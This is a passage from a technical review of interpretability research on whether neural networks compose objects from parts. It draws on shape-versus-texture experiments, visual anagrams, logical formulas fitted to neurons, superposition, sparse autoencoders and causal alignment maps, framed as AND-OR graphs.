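Small patches were no longer enough to classify the images, but ResNet-50 still did fairly well. After this training, it also classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore depends on which features help classify the training images, as we would expect from the local account, and is not a fixed property of the architecture.

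Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the cue-conflict experiment. They point out that the "texture" taken from an object often includes pieces of its outline as well as its colour. The program also spread this texture over the background, so the images contained much more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have pushed them towards shape.

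The first objection matters most here. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used textures such as a crowd of bottles, in which each bottle has an intact shape. A network that labels a cat covered in bottles as "bottle" may therefore be recognising the small bottle shapes. The experiment shows that networks favour small-scale evidence, whether or not that evidence should be called "texture", but it doesn't test whether their responses depend on how larger pieces fit together.

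### Rearranged silhouettes

Silhouettes have no surface texture, so they allow a more direct test of arrangement. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) disrupted the overall shape of silhouettes while preserving local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. Altering the local contour while preserving the overall shape stopped the networks from classifying the silhouettes accurately but caused people no difficulty.

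In 2020, Baker, Lu and colleagues retrained AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 to tell circles from squares. They then showed the networks large circles made of small corners and large squares made of small curves. The networks classified these figures by their local contours. Further retraining made them respond more to the overall shape, but not to the spatial configuration of its elements.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, applied a milder rearrangement to animal silhouettes. They cut each one along its horizontal midline, flipped the lower half and joined it back on, so that, for example, the legs and the head faced opposite ways. This made the animals harder for people to recognise, but not for the networks. Making the networks more like the brain did not change this result.

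All three studies fit the local account, but silhouettes have limits as a test of it. Flipping half of a symmetric shape doesn't change it, and a black outline hides much of the detail that would show whether the parts fit together. Networks trained on colour photographs also recognise silhouettes much worse than people do, so they may respond to arrangement differently in silhouettes than in photographs.

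### Shuffled photographs

Burgert and colleagues returned to photographs. They cut each one into a grid of square tiles and shuffled the tiles. In a separate condition, they smoothed away the surface texture but kept the main edges. The 800 photographs came from 16 categories, and the twenty human participants saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

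| Viewer | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

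Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by only about a fifth, while shuffling small tiles reduced it by nearly three-quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend on local shape rather than texture.

This does not refute the local account. Shuffling would leave a sum of local evidence unchanged only if it kept each piece of evidence intact, and it often cuts through them. The small tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 3% of the 33-pixel squares in a photograph lie wholly within one tile. The rest straddle a cut, so shuffling would spoil them for a BagNet too. The large tiles are about 75 pixels wide and leave about 44% of these squares intact. On photographs shuffled with the large tiles, the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy, although the parts of the object were in the wrong places. Burgert and colleagues have thus changed the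 view of what the local clues are, but their results give little sign that this network needs large parts in their proper places.

The test is limited because a viewer can be sensitive to arrangement and still recognise a shuffled photograph. People know where an elephant's trunk belongs, yet they kept 96.5% of their accuracy with the large tiles shuffled, because a trunk or a keyboard is recognisable anywhere. The experiment also favoured high scores because the researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with great confidence, and because some of the models had trained on images with patches blanked out, which resemble shuffled tiles. A decisive test needs images that can't be identified from the pieces alone.

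### One set of squares, two animals

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made such images. Each anagram consists of 16 square pieces that show one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A diffusion model generated both at once. At each step of removing noise, the model computed a change that would make the picture more like a wolf. The program then rearranged the squares, and the model computed a change that would make the result more like an elephant. The program put the squares of the second change back in the first order and added the two changes together.

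The test has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal, and a network gets credit only if it recognises both members of a pair. Random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81. A classifier that added up evidence from the separate squares would get no pairs right, because it would give both pictures in a pair the same label. It could tell them apart only by using the seams between squares, where each arrangement creates different small patterns.

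BagNets can look across the seams, so they show how much this helps. Their scores ranged from 1.38% to 5.5%, or between one and four of the 72 pairs. The scores of the other models varied widely:

| Model | Training | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33 pixels | labelled photographs | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | labelled photographs | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | labelled photographs | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 61.11% |
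| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with text | 77.78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | images with text | 77.78% |

The last four are vision transformers. The best of the 86 models came close to human performance. This is strong evidence that some networks use the arrangement of large pieces, because neither the pieces nor their seams were enough to identify the animals.

Architecture alone doesn't explain the difference. The ViT trained on labelled photographs and the SigLIP model have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.35% and 74.96%), but SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. Their training differs in more than one way, though, so we can't attribute the gain to SigLIP's training on text. SigLIP also classified each picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the categories, while most of the other models chose among ImageNet's classes. DINOv2 did not have this advantage and still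 recognised 44 of the 72 pairs.

Geirhos and colleagues' remedy of training on repainted images greatly increased the preference for shape over texture but had little or no effect on the score. A network can therefore learn to ignore texture without learning to use the arrangement of large pieces, since it can rely on local contours, which also count as shape.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones because the anagrams look like simple paintings on a grey background, and a network trained only on labelled photographs may have trouble with any such picture. A network that recognised each picture independently 41% of the time would get both members of a pair right about 17% of the time, as ResNet-50 did. Doshi and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. In every layer of ResNet-50, two pictures of different animals made from the same squares had more similar activations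 than two pictures of the same animal made from different squares. In EVA-CLIP, the shared squares mattered most in the early layers, but the animal began to matter soon after the midpoint, and by the end the shared squares made no difference. ResNet-50's low score therefore seems to reflect a failure to combine the pieces into a whole, and not just trouble with paintings.

### How distant pieces affect each other

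A vision transformer's attention updates each patch of the image with a weighted mixture of information from other patches, so researchers can block exchanges over particular distances and see what changes. (These patches are the network's own small squares, not the 16 pieces of the anagram.)

Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2, which divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. At a chosen stage, they let each patch attend only to patches one or two steps away, or only to patches further off. They did not restrict the class token, an extra element that gathers information from all the patches for the final decision. The anagram score fell sharply when patches could attend only to nearby patches, especially in the middle stages, but hardly changed when they could attend only to distant ones. Restricting attention to nearby patches had less effect in the ViT trained on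 labelled photographs, which had a low score to begin with.

Doshi and colleagues infer that attention beyond two patches is necessary and sufficient for a high score. The evidence that it is necessary is good, at least in the middle stages. Whether it is sufficient is less certain, because they restricted attention at one stage at a time, so the network could still combine neighbouring patches at the others. The restriction also changed the class token considerably, so it may have disrupted recognition in general. Comparing the drop in performance on anagrams with the drop on ordinary photographs would show how much of the drop on anagrams is specific to arrangement.

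*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a later conference abstract, separates the activations of each patch into its position and its content. In the models with high scores, the layout of positions stays intact into the deeper layers, while distant patches change the content of each patch. Removing this influence from the middle stages makes the score collapse. An AND-node with links also needs both the content and the position of each part.

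The toy car's program used the simplest kind of parse, choosing the best wheel and the best window before combining them. In an anagram, however, the same square may have to serve as part of a wolf's ear and part of an elephant's leg, so the network can't determine what the square shows until it has taken the rest of the picture into account. An AND-OR graph can represent this if it keeps both readings as hypotheses and chooses between them by their fit with other parts, as Zhu and Mumford's bicycle parser does. It can't if each terminal node outputs only its best reading.

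### Joining broken outlines

Other experiments test arrangement at a smaller scale by breaking up an object's outline. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, people and networks saw drawings made of short line segments or dots and chose which of 12 objects each one showed. People were right roughly 20% to 80% of the time, depending on how fragmented the drawing was, while most networks did only slightly better than chance at every level of fragmentation. Recognising such a drawing requires grouping pieces that lie along the same curve, a relation that Zhu and Mumford's links represent.

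*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports similar failures in most of a much larger set of models. People were still 50% accurate when only 35% of the fragments were left. Most models scored barely above chance, even when the researchers adapted the final classification step to the task. But larger models trained on more data did better, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts text and images, performed almost identically to people. OpenAI has since released much more capable models, so there is no reason to treat poor contour integration as a lasting limit of neural networks. But success on these drawings doesn't show how GPT-4o joins the fragments, or whether it also relies on the arrangement of parts when a photograph offers easier clues.

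### How strictly networks require the parts together

A network can use the arrangement of parts without requiring the right one. For example, if the local clues in a photograph add up to 3.1 for a car and 1.0 for a bus, and scrambling the parts lowers the car's score by 1.5, the car still scores higher, 1.6 to 1.0. In an anagram, the clues might add up to 3.0 for both the wolf and the elephant, so even a small penalty for the wrong arrangement determines which scores higher. This would explain how one kind of model can do well on both tests. CLIP's vision transformer tolerated shuffled photographs about as well as people did, and closely related models had the highest anagram scores.

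The AND condition is therefore a matter of degree, and it has two requirements: the parts must be in the right arrangement, and every part must be present. BagNets fail the arrangement requirement for anything larger than their patches. VGG-16 comes close to failing it, and ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs meets it weakly. DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP meet it for painted animals made of 16 large squares. None of these experiments suggests that any of the models requires every part, as a strict AND would. The tests with obstructed vehicles are evidence against it, since ordinary networks trained on such images still recognised most vehicles with more than half of each one covered. For these networks, an AND-node is best understood as a sum with links, like the one in the toy car.

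The squares of an anagram are also not parts in the grammar's sense, since a square may contain half an eye and some background. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how networks compose an object from its parts. To test for an AND-node with an ear and a snout as its children, one would have to locate the activations for each in a network such as DINOv2, move or remove one of them, and check whether the other still counts towards the head.

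## Whether networks treat alternatives as one part

An OR-node groups alternatives that play the same role in a larger whole, as spoked and plain wheels do in a car. Units that respond to several alternatives are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the alternatives play the same role. The InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars computes an OR, but a cat's face and the front of a car are not two versions of one part. A network that confused them would misclassify both animals and vehicles.

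### The swap test

Two checks help to separate these cases. One is whether later layers respond in the same way to either alternative. The other is whether the response to the larger pattern stays the same when one alternative replaces the other and nothing else changes. This swap needs a control, since a car detector that ignores wheels would also respond equally to a spoked and a plain one. With invented scores based on the toy car, three kinds of detector would behave like this:

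| Detector | Spoked wheel | Plain wheel | No wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts either wheel | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Ignores wheels | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Accepts only spoked wheels | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Only the detector in the top row has an OR-node for wheels. Deep networks trained on the Random Hierarchy Model behave like that detector, since exchanging synonyms doesn't change the activations in their later layers, even though the answer still depends on the symbols. For photographs, the best example so far is InceptionV1's union of left-facing and right-facing dog heads, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the network's weights.

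### Logical formulas for units

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for a logical formula to match each unit, to find out which alternatives ordinary units combine. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and corridors. People had labelled the test images pixel by pixel with 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts and colours. Mu and Andreas counted a unit as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest. They measured how well a formula fit by its intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels where the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one is the case.

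The program uses beam search because there are too many formulas to try. It keeps the ten best-fitting concepts, extends each with one more concept using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results, and continues until the formulas reach a maximum length. For example, the best single concept for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17. The ten-concept formula included tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excluded football fields.

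On average, the IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Some increase was inevitable, because a search that allows ten concepts can also return one. The fit also remained poor. If a unit is active on 100 pixels and its formula is true on 100, an IoU of 0.099 means they share only 18 pixels.

Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged what each unit had learned:

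- 50 units combined concepts with related names, such as various kinds of tower.
- 28 combined concepts that look alike but have unrelated names. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the unit responded to vertical rails.
- 10 responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".
- 40 responded to at least some unrelated things.

Roughly six in ten units grouped things with something in common, and three in ten were polysemantic. The division between the two groups depends on what the person reading the formula notices. Cradles, buses and fire escapes seem unrelated until someone notices that they all have rails, which had no label of their own. Some of the 40 polysemantic units may also respond to a shared feature that nobody noticed.

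The formulas are less informative about AND-nodes. Their AND is true at a pixel with both labels, such as water and blue, so it can't express that a wheel is next to a window. Mu and Andreas left such spatial relations for later work.

They did test how the rest of the network handles an unrelated alternative. One unit that contributes strongly to the class "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's classification changed from corridor to clean room. The final classification, which is the only step after this unit's layer, evidently didn't distinguish the igloo from the unit's usual evidence for clean rooms. Pasting in the igloo did not have the same effect on other networks trained on the same scenes. An AND-OR graph of this particular network may therefore have to list igloos as evidence for a clean room, even though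 a sensible grammar of rooms would not include them.

Alternatives can also play the same role without meaning the same thing. Mu and Andreas studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They found a unit that responds to "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" in the second sentence and raises the score for "contradiction".

### Better searches and untested clauses

Later work has extended these formulas. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected that the formulas cover only a unit's highest activations, and searched for formulas for several ranges of activation. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human labels with labels from a model, so a user can add a missing concept such as vertical rails.

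A poor fit could also mean that beam search had missed a better formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, therefore wrote a program that is certain to find the best formula of a given length. It calculates the highest IoU that any extension of a formula could reach, and discards the formula if another is certain to do better. Beam search had failed to find the best formula for 9% of the units tested in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. But the best formulas fitted these units only slightly better, with an average IoU of 0.077 instead of 0.073 in ResNet-18. The search is therefore not the main reason for the poor fit, since even the best short combinations of the labelled concepts don't describe these units well.

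One of their examples shows why a formula that contains an OR isn't enough to establish an OR-node. Beam search produced the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" for one unit. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" fits exactly as well. A dining room rules out both alternatives in the first formula but only flowers in the second. Testing the unit on an image of a ball pit in a dining room would decide between them.

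### Parts spread over several units

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) started from parts instead of units. They measured how well the channels of an AlexNet retrained to detect objects could detect 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. They made detection easier by using images from the network's own training set, looking only inside the box around each object, and training a correction that turned each channel's response into a box of the right size.

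The best single channel for each part in the last convolutional layer had an average precision of 19.0 out of 100, averaged over all parts. A program then searched for the best set of channels for each part and pooled their detections, which raised the average to 24.2. These sets averaged about 19 channels. For a cow's head, the best channel scored 24.6 and a set of 34 scored 41.7, while a single channel was enough for a person's head and scored 58.2. Even with the best set, only 34 of the 105 parts reached a score of 30. Large parts and parts that distinguish an object from others, such as torsos and wheels, scored highest.

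Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that different channels learn different appearances of the same part. Pooling the channels' detections is an OR, but the researchers' program did this. The network might combine the same channels in a later layer, or use each for something else.

People also looked at the ten strongest activations of every channel for each kind of object. On average, only 7% of the channels consistently marked a part of that object, and most of the others marked nothing recognisable. Some channels responded to wheels on both cars and bicycles, as a shared wheel node would. One responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. The researchers suggest that these may have something in common that people don't notice. This could be their position, because all three are usually at the bottom of the object and the images were cropped to fit the object. The formula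 "wheel OR leg OR paw" would fit both a channel that mixes three unrelated parts and one that detects whatever an object stands on.

### More features than units

Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has units by having unrelated features share units. Suppose a layer has four units, and each feature activates two of them. Four units form six pairs, so the layer can represent six features. A cat's face might activate units 1 and 2, the front of a car units 1 and 3, and a wheel units 2 and 3. Unit 1 then responds to both cat faces and car fronts, but a later unit can still tell them apart. If the later unit has weights of 1 for units 1 and 2 and −1 for units 3 and 4, it receives 2 from a cat's face, 0 from any feature that shares one unit with the cat's face, and −2 from the feature that shares none.

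This works only if the features rarely occur together. A cat's face and the feature on units 3 and 4 together activate all four units, the same pattern that the front of a car and the feature on units 2 and 4 would produce.

In an AND-OR graph of this layer, each node is a direction across the four units. Unit 1 computes an OR, but the graph has no node for it because later layers don't have to treat its alternatives alike. Formulas for single units can therefore show OR-nodes that don't exist, and they omit real ones that don't correspond to a single unit.

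### Many ANDs from few units

Computing new features in superposition is harder than storing them. With 100 inputs, giving each pairwise AND its own unit takes 4,950 units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a construction that needs far fewer units when there are many inputs. Each unit receives a random subset of the inputs and becomes active if at least two of them are present. To read off "wheel and window", a later layer averages the units whose subsets contain both. If both are present, all these units are active. If only the wheel is present, a unit is active only when its subset contains another input that is present, which is rare if few inputs are present at once.

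For m inputs, this takes a number of units that grows roughly as m^(2/3), even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists lower growth rates of roughly √m if the designer also chooses how to encode the inputs, and roughly (log m)⁸ if each input has its own unit. These formulas describe growth and omit constants. For 100 inputs, (log m)⁸ is about 200,000, so using a separate unit for each pair would take far fewer units.

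*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) compares computation with storage. About √M · log M units are enough to compute M pairwise ANDs, and the number can't be much below √M, whereas storing M features can take as few as about log M units. Ignoring constants, storing a million features takes about 20 units, and computing a million ANDs takes more than a thousand. A network can therefore store many more features than it can newly compute in one layer.

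In all these results, people chose the weights. The results prove that a small layer can contain many AND-nodes, but not that training produces such a layer.

### What training finds in small networks

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute all the pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs. Most runs used 1,000 hidden units and had three inputs present at a time. After training, every hidden unit received every input with one of two weights, about 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern. Training did not find the construction, in which most weights are zero.

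For any two inputs, this divides the hidden units into four groups. With a constant of 0.05 added to each sum and the other inputs ignored, their activations are as follows:

| Inputs present | A (0.1, 0.1) | B (0.1, −0.25) | C (−0.25, 0.1) | D (−0.25, −0.25) | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
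| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output layer computes the AND as 4(A − B − C + D). Newgas points out that other weights give any other logical function of the two inputs. For example, 4A + (8/3)(B + C) − (28/3)D gives the OR. The same hidden units can therefore supply both an AND and an OR, depending only on the output weights, and no single unit is an AND-node or an OR-node. The other inputs add noise, which the output layer reduces by averaging over many units. When ten or more inputs were present, some networks stopped computing ANDs and approximately added the two inputs instead.

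In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found networks that are easier to read. One, with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units, learned an OR of eight two-input ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. The hidden layer computed the ANDs, and the output unit computed the OR. Among the hidden units with positive weights to the output, the two inputs of each AND had nearly identical patterns of positive and negative weights. The AND of inputs 3 and 11, for instance, used six hidden units, one of which also served three other ANDs.

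A program recovered the formula from the weights alone by pairing each input with the one whose weights were most similar, ignoring their signs. It got nearly every pair right as long as the network had been trained on enough examples to learn the formula well.

These networks didn't have to compute more ANDs than they had units. With ANDs of four inputs, errors began to accumulate once there were about as many ANDs as hidden units. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't really achieve superposition in that experiment.

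Two other experiments by Adler and colleagues bear more directly on OR-nodes. In one, the formula to learn was an AND of eight ORs, beginning "(x₃ or x₁₁) and (x₉ or x₁₂)". They expected the hidden layer to compute the ORs, but it instead detected when both inputs of a pair were absent, and any such pair turned the output off. The two calculations are logically equivalent, but the formula's OR-node for x₃ and x₁₁ corresponds to an AND of two absences in the network. Knowing the function a network computes is not enough to tell which alternatives it groups.

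In the other experiment, a network learned to say whether a row of 128 inputs contained four consecutive ones. The labels did not indicate where they were. Yet a program that read only the hidden units with positive output weights listed exactly the right positions for 82.6% of the test inputs. The hidden layer represented the alternative positions separately, and the network merged them only at the output.

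### Swapping the codes of two features

Researchers have disagreed about whether training leads networks to compute in superposition. An earlier toy model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 units, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced its advantage to noise that mixed different inputs into the labels. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed this mixing in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Their network learned only half of the functions when trained to minimise the squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily.

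Each input activated between five and seven units, and each unit was active for 10 to 12 inputs, much as in the example with four units. The researchers then moved the activations produced by one input to the units that normally represent another. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output switched to the other input. This change in output shows that the network doesn't treat the features as alternatives, even though they share units.

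This is good evidence that a trained network can identify features by combinations of units. But each of the 100 functions depends on only one input, so the network had no ANDs or ORs of different inputs to compute.

### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

Ordinary networks have no known formula, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for their features. An autoencoder might list cat faces and car fronts as separate features, even if the network represents both with the same unit. The alternatives it finds also depend on the length of its list.

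*Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an autoencoder that learns a hierarchy of features, notes that an autoencoder may have one feature for commas and another for question marks, but none for punctuation marks in general. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it gets worse as the autoencoder's list of features grows. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as replacing one broad feature with several narrower ones that together cover the same inputs and hardly overlap. The broad feature and its replacements look just like an OR-node and its children.

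In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover. Suppose an autoencoder has features for fruit and for apples. An apple should activate both, but training penalises each active feature. If the apple feature's direction includes whatever apples share with other fruit, it can represent an apple by itself, at half the penalty. The fruit feature then responds to pears and bananas but not to apples. Someone who treats this feature as the OR-node would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't group apples with other fruit.

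Jinyuan Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, studies the opposite outcome, in which a whole family collapses into one shared direction, and calls this absorption too. Suppose k members of a family are active at once, each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, and each active feature costs λ. Separate features for the members cost kλ and leave no error. A single feature for the family costs λ plus an error of kα². The single feature is therefore cheaper when

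λ > α² · k / (k − 1).

For two active members and α = 0.5, this requires λ to be above 0.5. If only one member is active, the family feature never gives a lower loss, because its loss is λ + α² instead of λ. The alternatives at an OR-node usually exclude each other, so by this reasoning an autoencoder that can only use one option will learn separate features for spoked wheels and plain wheels instead of a single feature for wheels.

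Zhang tested whether real autoencoders follow the predicted ordering, using families of words and the small language model Pythia-160m. On families kept out of the initial analysis, the gap between parent and child directions had a partial correlation of −0.605 with the prediction in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11. Randomly assembled families did not match these correlations. The result supports the theory of which directions an autoencoder learns, but doesn't show how the language model uses them.

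A large enough autoencoder may recover both the general feature and its alternatives. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) analyses families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active at a time. Applied to wheels, its model predicts that a small autoencoder learns one feature for the whole family, a medium one learns "spoked wheel" and "plain wheel" but loses the general feature, and a large one learns "wheel", "spoked" and "plain" separately. If so, failing to find a general wheel feature in a medium autoencoder is no evidence that the network lacks one.

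### Kinds of thing and interchangeable parts

Even a perfect hierarchy of features might be only a taxonomy, which sorts things into kinds. *A Geometric View* describes a hierarchy as set inclusion (every apple is a fruit). The children of an OR-node must also be able to replace each other in something larger. Dog heads and horse heads are both animal heads, but a dog's body with a horse's head isn't a dog. A comma and a question mark are both punctuation marks, but swapping them usually spoils the sentence.

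Parts can also be interchangeable without being the same kind of thing. A chair can stand on four legs or a single column. An autoencoder may never group these under one parent, because they look quite different, even if a later layer treats either as a chair's support.

Autoencoder features make the swap test possible in ordinary networks. A researcher could take the activations for a car with spoked wheels, subtract the spoked-wheel direction, add the plain-wheel direction and measure how strongly the car features respond. If the network treats the two kinds of wheel as one part, the response should stay about the same after the swap and fall when neither direction is present. The result may depend on the layer and the task. Spoked and plain wheels might be interchangeable for telling cars from boats but not for telling one model of car from another.

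### Alternatives that vary continuously

Some alternatives vary continuously, so they don't form a natural list. A wheel seen from the side is round, and it gradually narrows to an upright bar as the car turns towards the camera. Any boundary between "side view" and "front view" is arbitrary. The same is true of the curves in InceptionV1 if their orientation is a position on a circle. Ten detectors spaced evenly around that circle would be 36° apart, so no curve would be more than 18° from the nearest one. That would cover the range well, but the choice of ten would still be arbitrary.

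A network can represent an orientation θ with just two values, cos θ and sin θ. A later unit with weights cos φ and sin φ receives

cos θ · cos φ + sin θ · sin φ = cos(θ − φ),

which is above 0.81 only when θ is within about 36° of φ. By changing φ and the threshold, a later layer can pick out any range of orientations up to a full half-circle and beyond, without a list of alternatives in the layer before.

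Feature splitting is a rough way to tell a family of distinct members from a continuous feature. A longer list of features shouldn't divide a family of two any further, while it can keep splitting a continuous feature into narrower ranges. The part graphs fitted to VGG-16, which kept gaining new appearances of a part, may be an example of this second case. But a family with very many distinct members would also keep splitting, so continued splitting only hints that a feature is continuous.

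Pose also breaks the assumption that alternatives combine freely. If each part of a car had its own OR-node for pose, the graph would permit a car with its wheels seen from the side and its windows from the front. The graph needs links to rule this out. The swap test also has to change. Replacing one wheel with a wheel seen from another angle should lower the response to the car, while turning the whole car should leave the response about the same.

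## When a graph that fits a network describes what it computes

Researchers have to decide which activations stand for a wheel before they can swap one kind of wheel for another inside a network. To measure interactions, they also have to decide what counts as one input variable and which value replaces it. With enough freedom in these decisions, they can make almost any graph fit almost any network.

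### A match that doesn't depend on training

AND interactions match masked outputs exactly for any function, including a network with random weights. Ren and colleagues nevertheless used this match to compare their method with others. For a five-layer network trained on census data, the effects calculated by the best competing method reproduced the outputs with a mean squared error of 34.7. Their own method's error was below 10⁻¹¹, which is only rounding error and would have been just as small before training.

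Evidence about training therefore has to come from the formula being short or from its terms recurring elsewhere. The formulas that Zhang and colleagues fitted to 1,024 masked outputs are short, with 100 terms each. If the outputs were independent random numbers, 100 terms chosen in advance would explain about a tenth of their variation. Choosing the best 100 from a list of 2,048 would explain more, but still far less than the formulas did, with their R² of 0.997.

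But random numbers are a weak comparison, because even an untrained network doesn't respond to masking at random. If hiding one block of a photograph changes the network's output slightly, and the changes from different blocks roughly add up, ten single-variable terms will fit well. The R² of 0.997 comes from trained models, so it doesn't show how much of the shortness is due to training. The group's record of VGG-16 during training suggests that training accounts for some of it, since interactions among many variables weakened in the first few passes through the data.

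The program also fitted the effects to all 1,024 masked versions, then calculated R² on the same versions. This R² shows how far the outputs can be compressed, but not whether the formula predicts outputs that weren't used in the fit.

### Two graphs for one function

Even a perfect match between inputs and outputs leaves open which inner nodes a network uses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine this with a task that has two natural AND-OR graphs. Each input consists of six short lists of numbers. Let p mean that lists 1 and 2 are equal, q that lists 3 and 4 are equal, and r that lists 5 and 6 are equal. The graphs are

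- And-Or-And: (p and q) or (q and r)
- And-Or: q and (p or r)

The inner nodes are "p and q" and "q and r" in the And-Or-And graph, and "q" and "p or r" in the And-Or graph. Both graphs give the same output for every input, so no analysis of inputs and outputs alone can distinguish the graphs. With p, q and r as the variables, they also have the same AND interactions, which are +1 for {p, q}, +1 for {q, r} and −1 for {p, q, r}.

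The And-Or and And-Or-And graphs can give different answers when we change an inner node. Take an input for which p, q and r are all true, and replace one node's value with its value from an input where q is false. Replacing "q" in the And-Or graph makes the answer false. Replacing "p and q" in the And-Or-And graph leaves the answer true, because "q and r" is still true.

Researchers can make the same kind of replacement in a network. They run it on a second input, copy the activations that stand for a node into a run on the first input, and check whether the network's answer matches the graph's answer after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two answers match. Calculating it requires an alignment map, which specifies the activations that stand for each node.

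Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest assigns individual units to each node. A linear map can assign each node directions that span many units. A non-linear map first passes the activations through a reversible neural network. The researchers can then swap part of the output and convert the result back to activations. For each kind, a program searches for the map that makes the most swaps succeed.

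They tested the maps on networks whose inner nodes they knew. They trained one small network to hold the two And-Or-And nodes in fixed halves of its second layer, and another to hold the two And-Or nodes in the same way. With linear maps, they could identify the right graph in both cases. Accuracy was essentially 100% for the graph each network was trained to hold, but only about 75% for And-Or on the first network and about 65% for And-Or-And on the second. With non-linear maps, both graphs scored close to 100% on both networks, so they could no longer tell which graph each network had been trained to hold.

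For a network trained only to give right answers, which graph fit better depended on the map. And-Or fit better with linear maps, while And-Or-And fell towards 50%, the level of chance, in the later layers. With a small non-linear map, And-Or-And came close to 100%, but And-Or never reached it in the second layer. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may first learn And-Or-And in a simple code and later change to a non-linear one.

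### Why a flexible map succeeds

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as digital images and sentences are.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
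4. The network has enough layers and units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's nodes.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition means that the activations always identify the input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute the value of every node from them, even if the network never computes that value. Most swaps produce a combination of node values that no real input would. The map can convert each of these combinations back into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough suitable activations, because each answer has uncountably many and there are only countably many swaps.

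In such an alignment, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and turn the final activations into an answer. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting and point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a program can learn the map from a limited number of examples.

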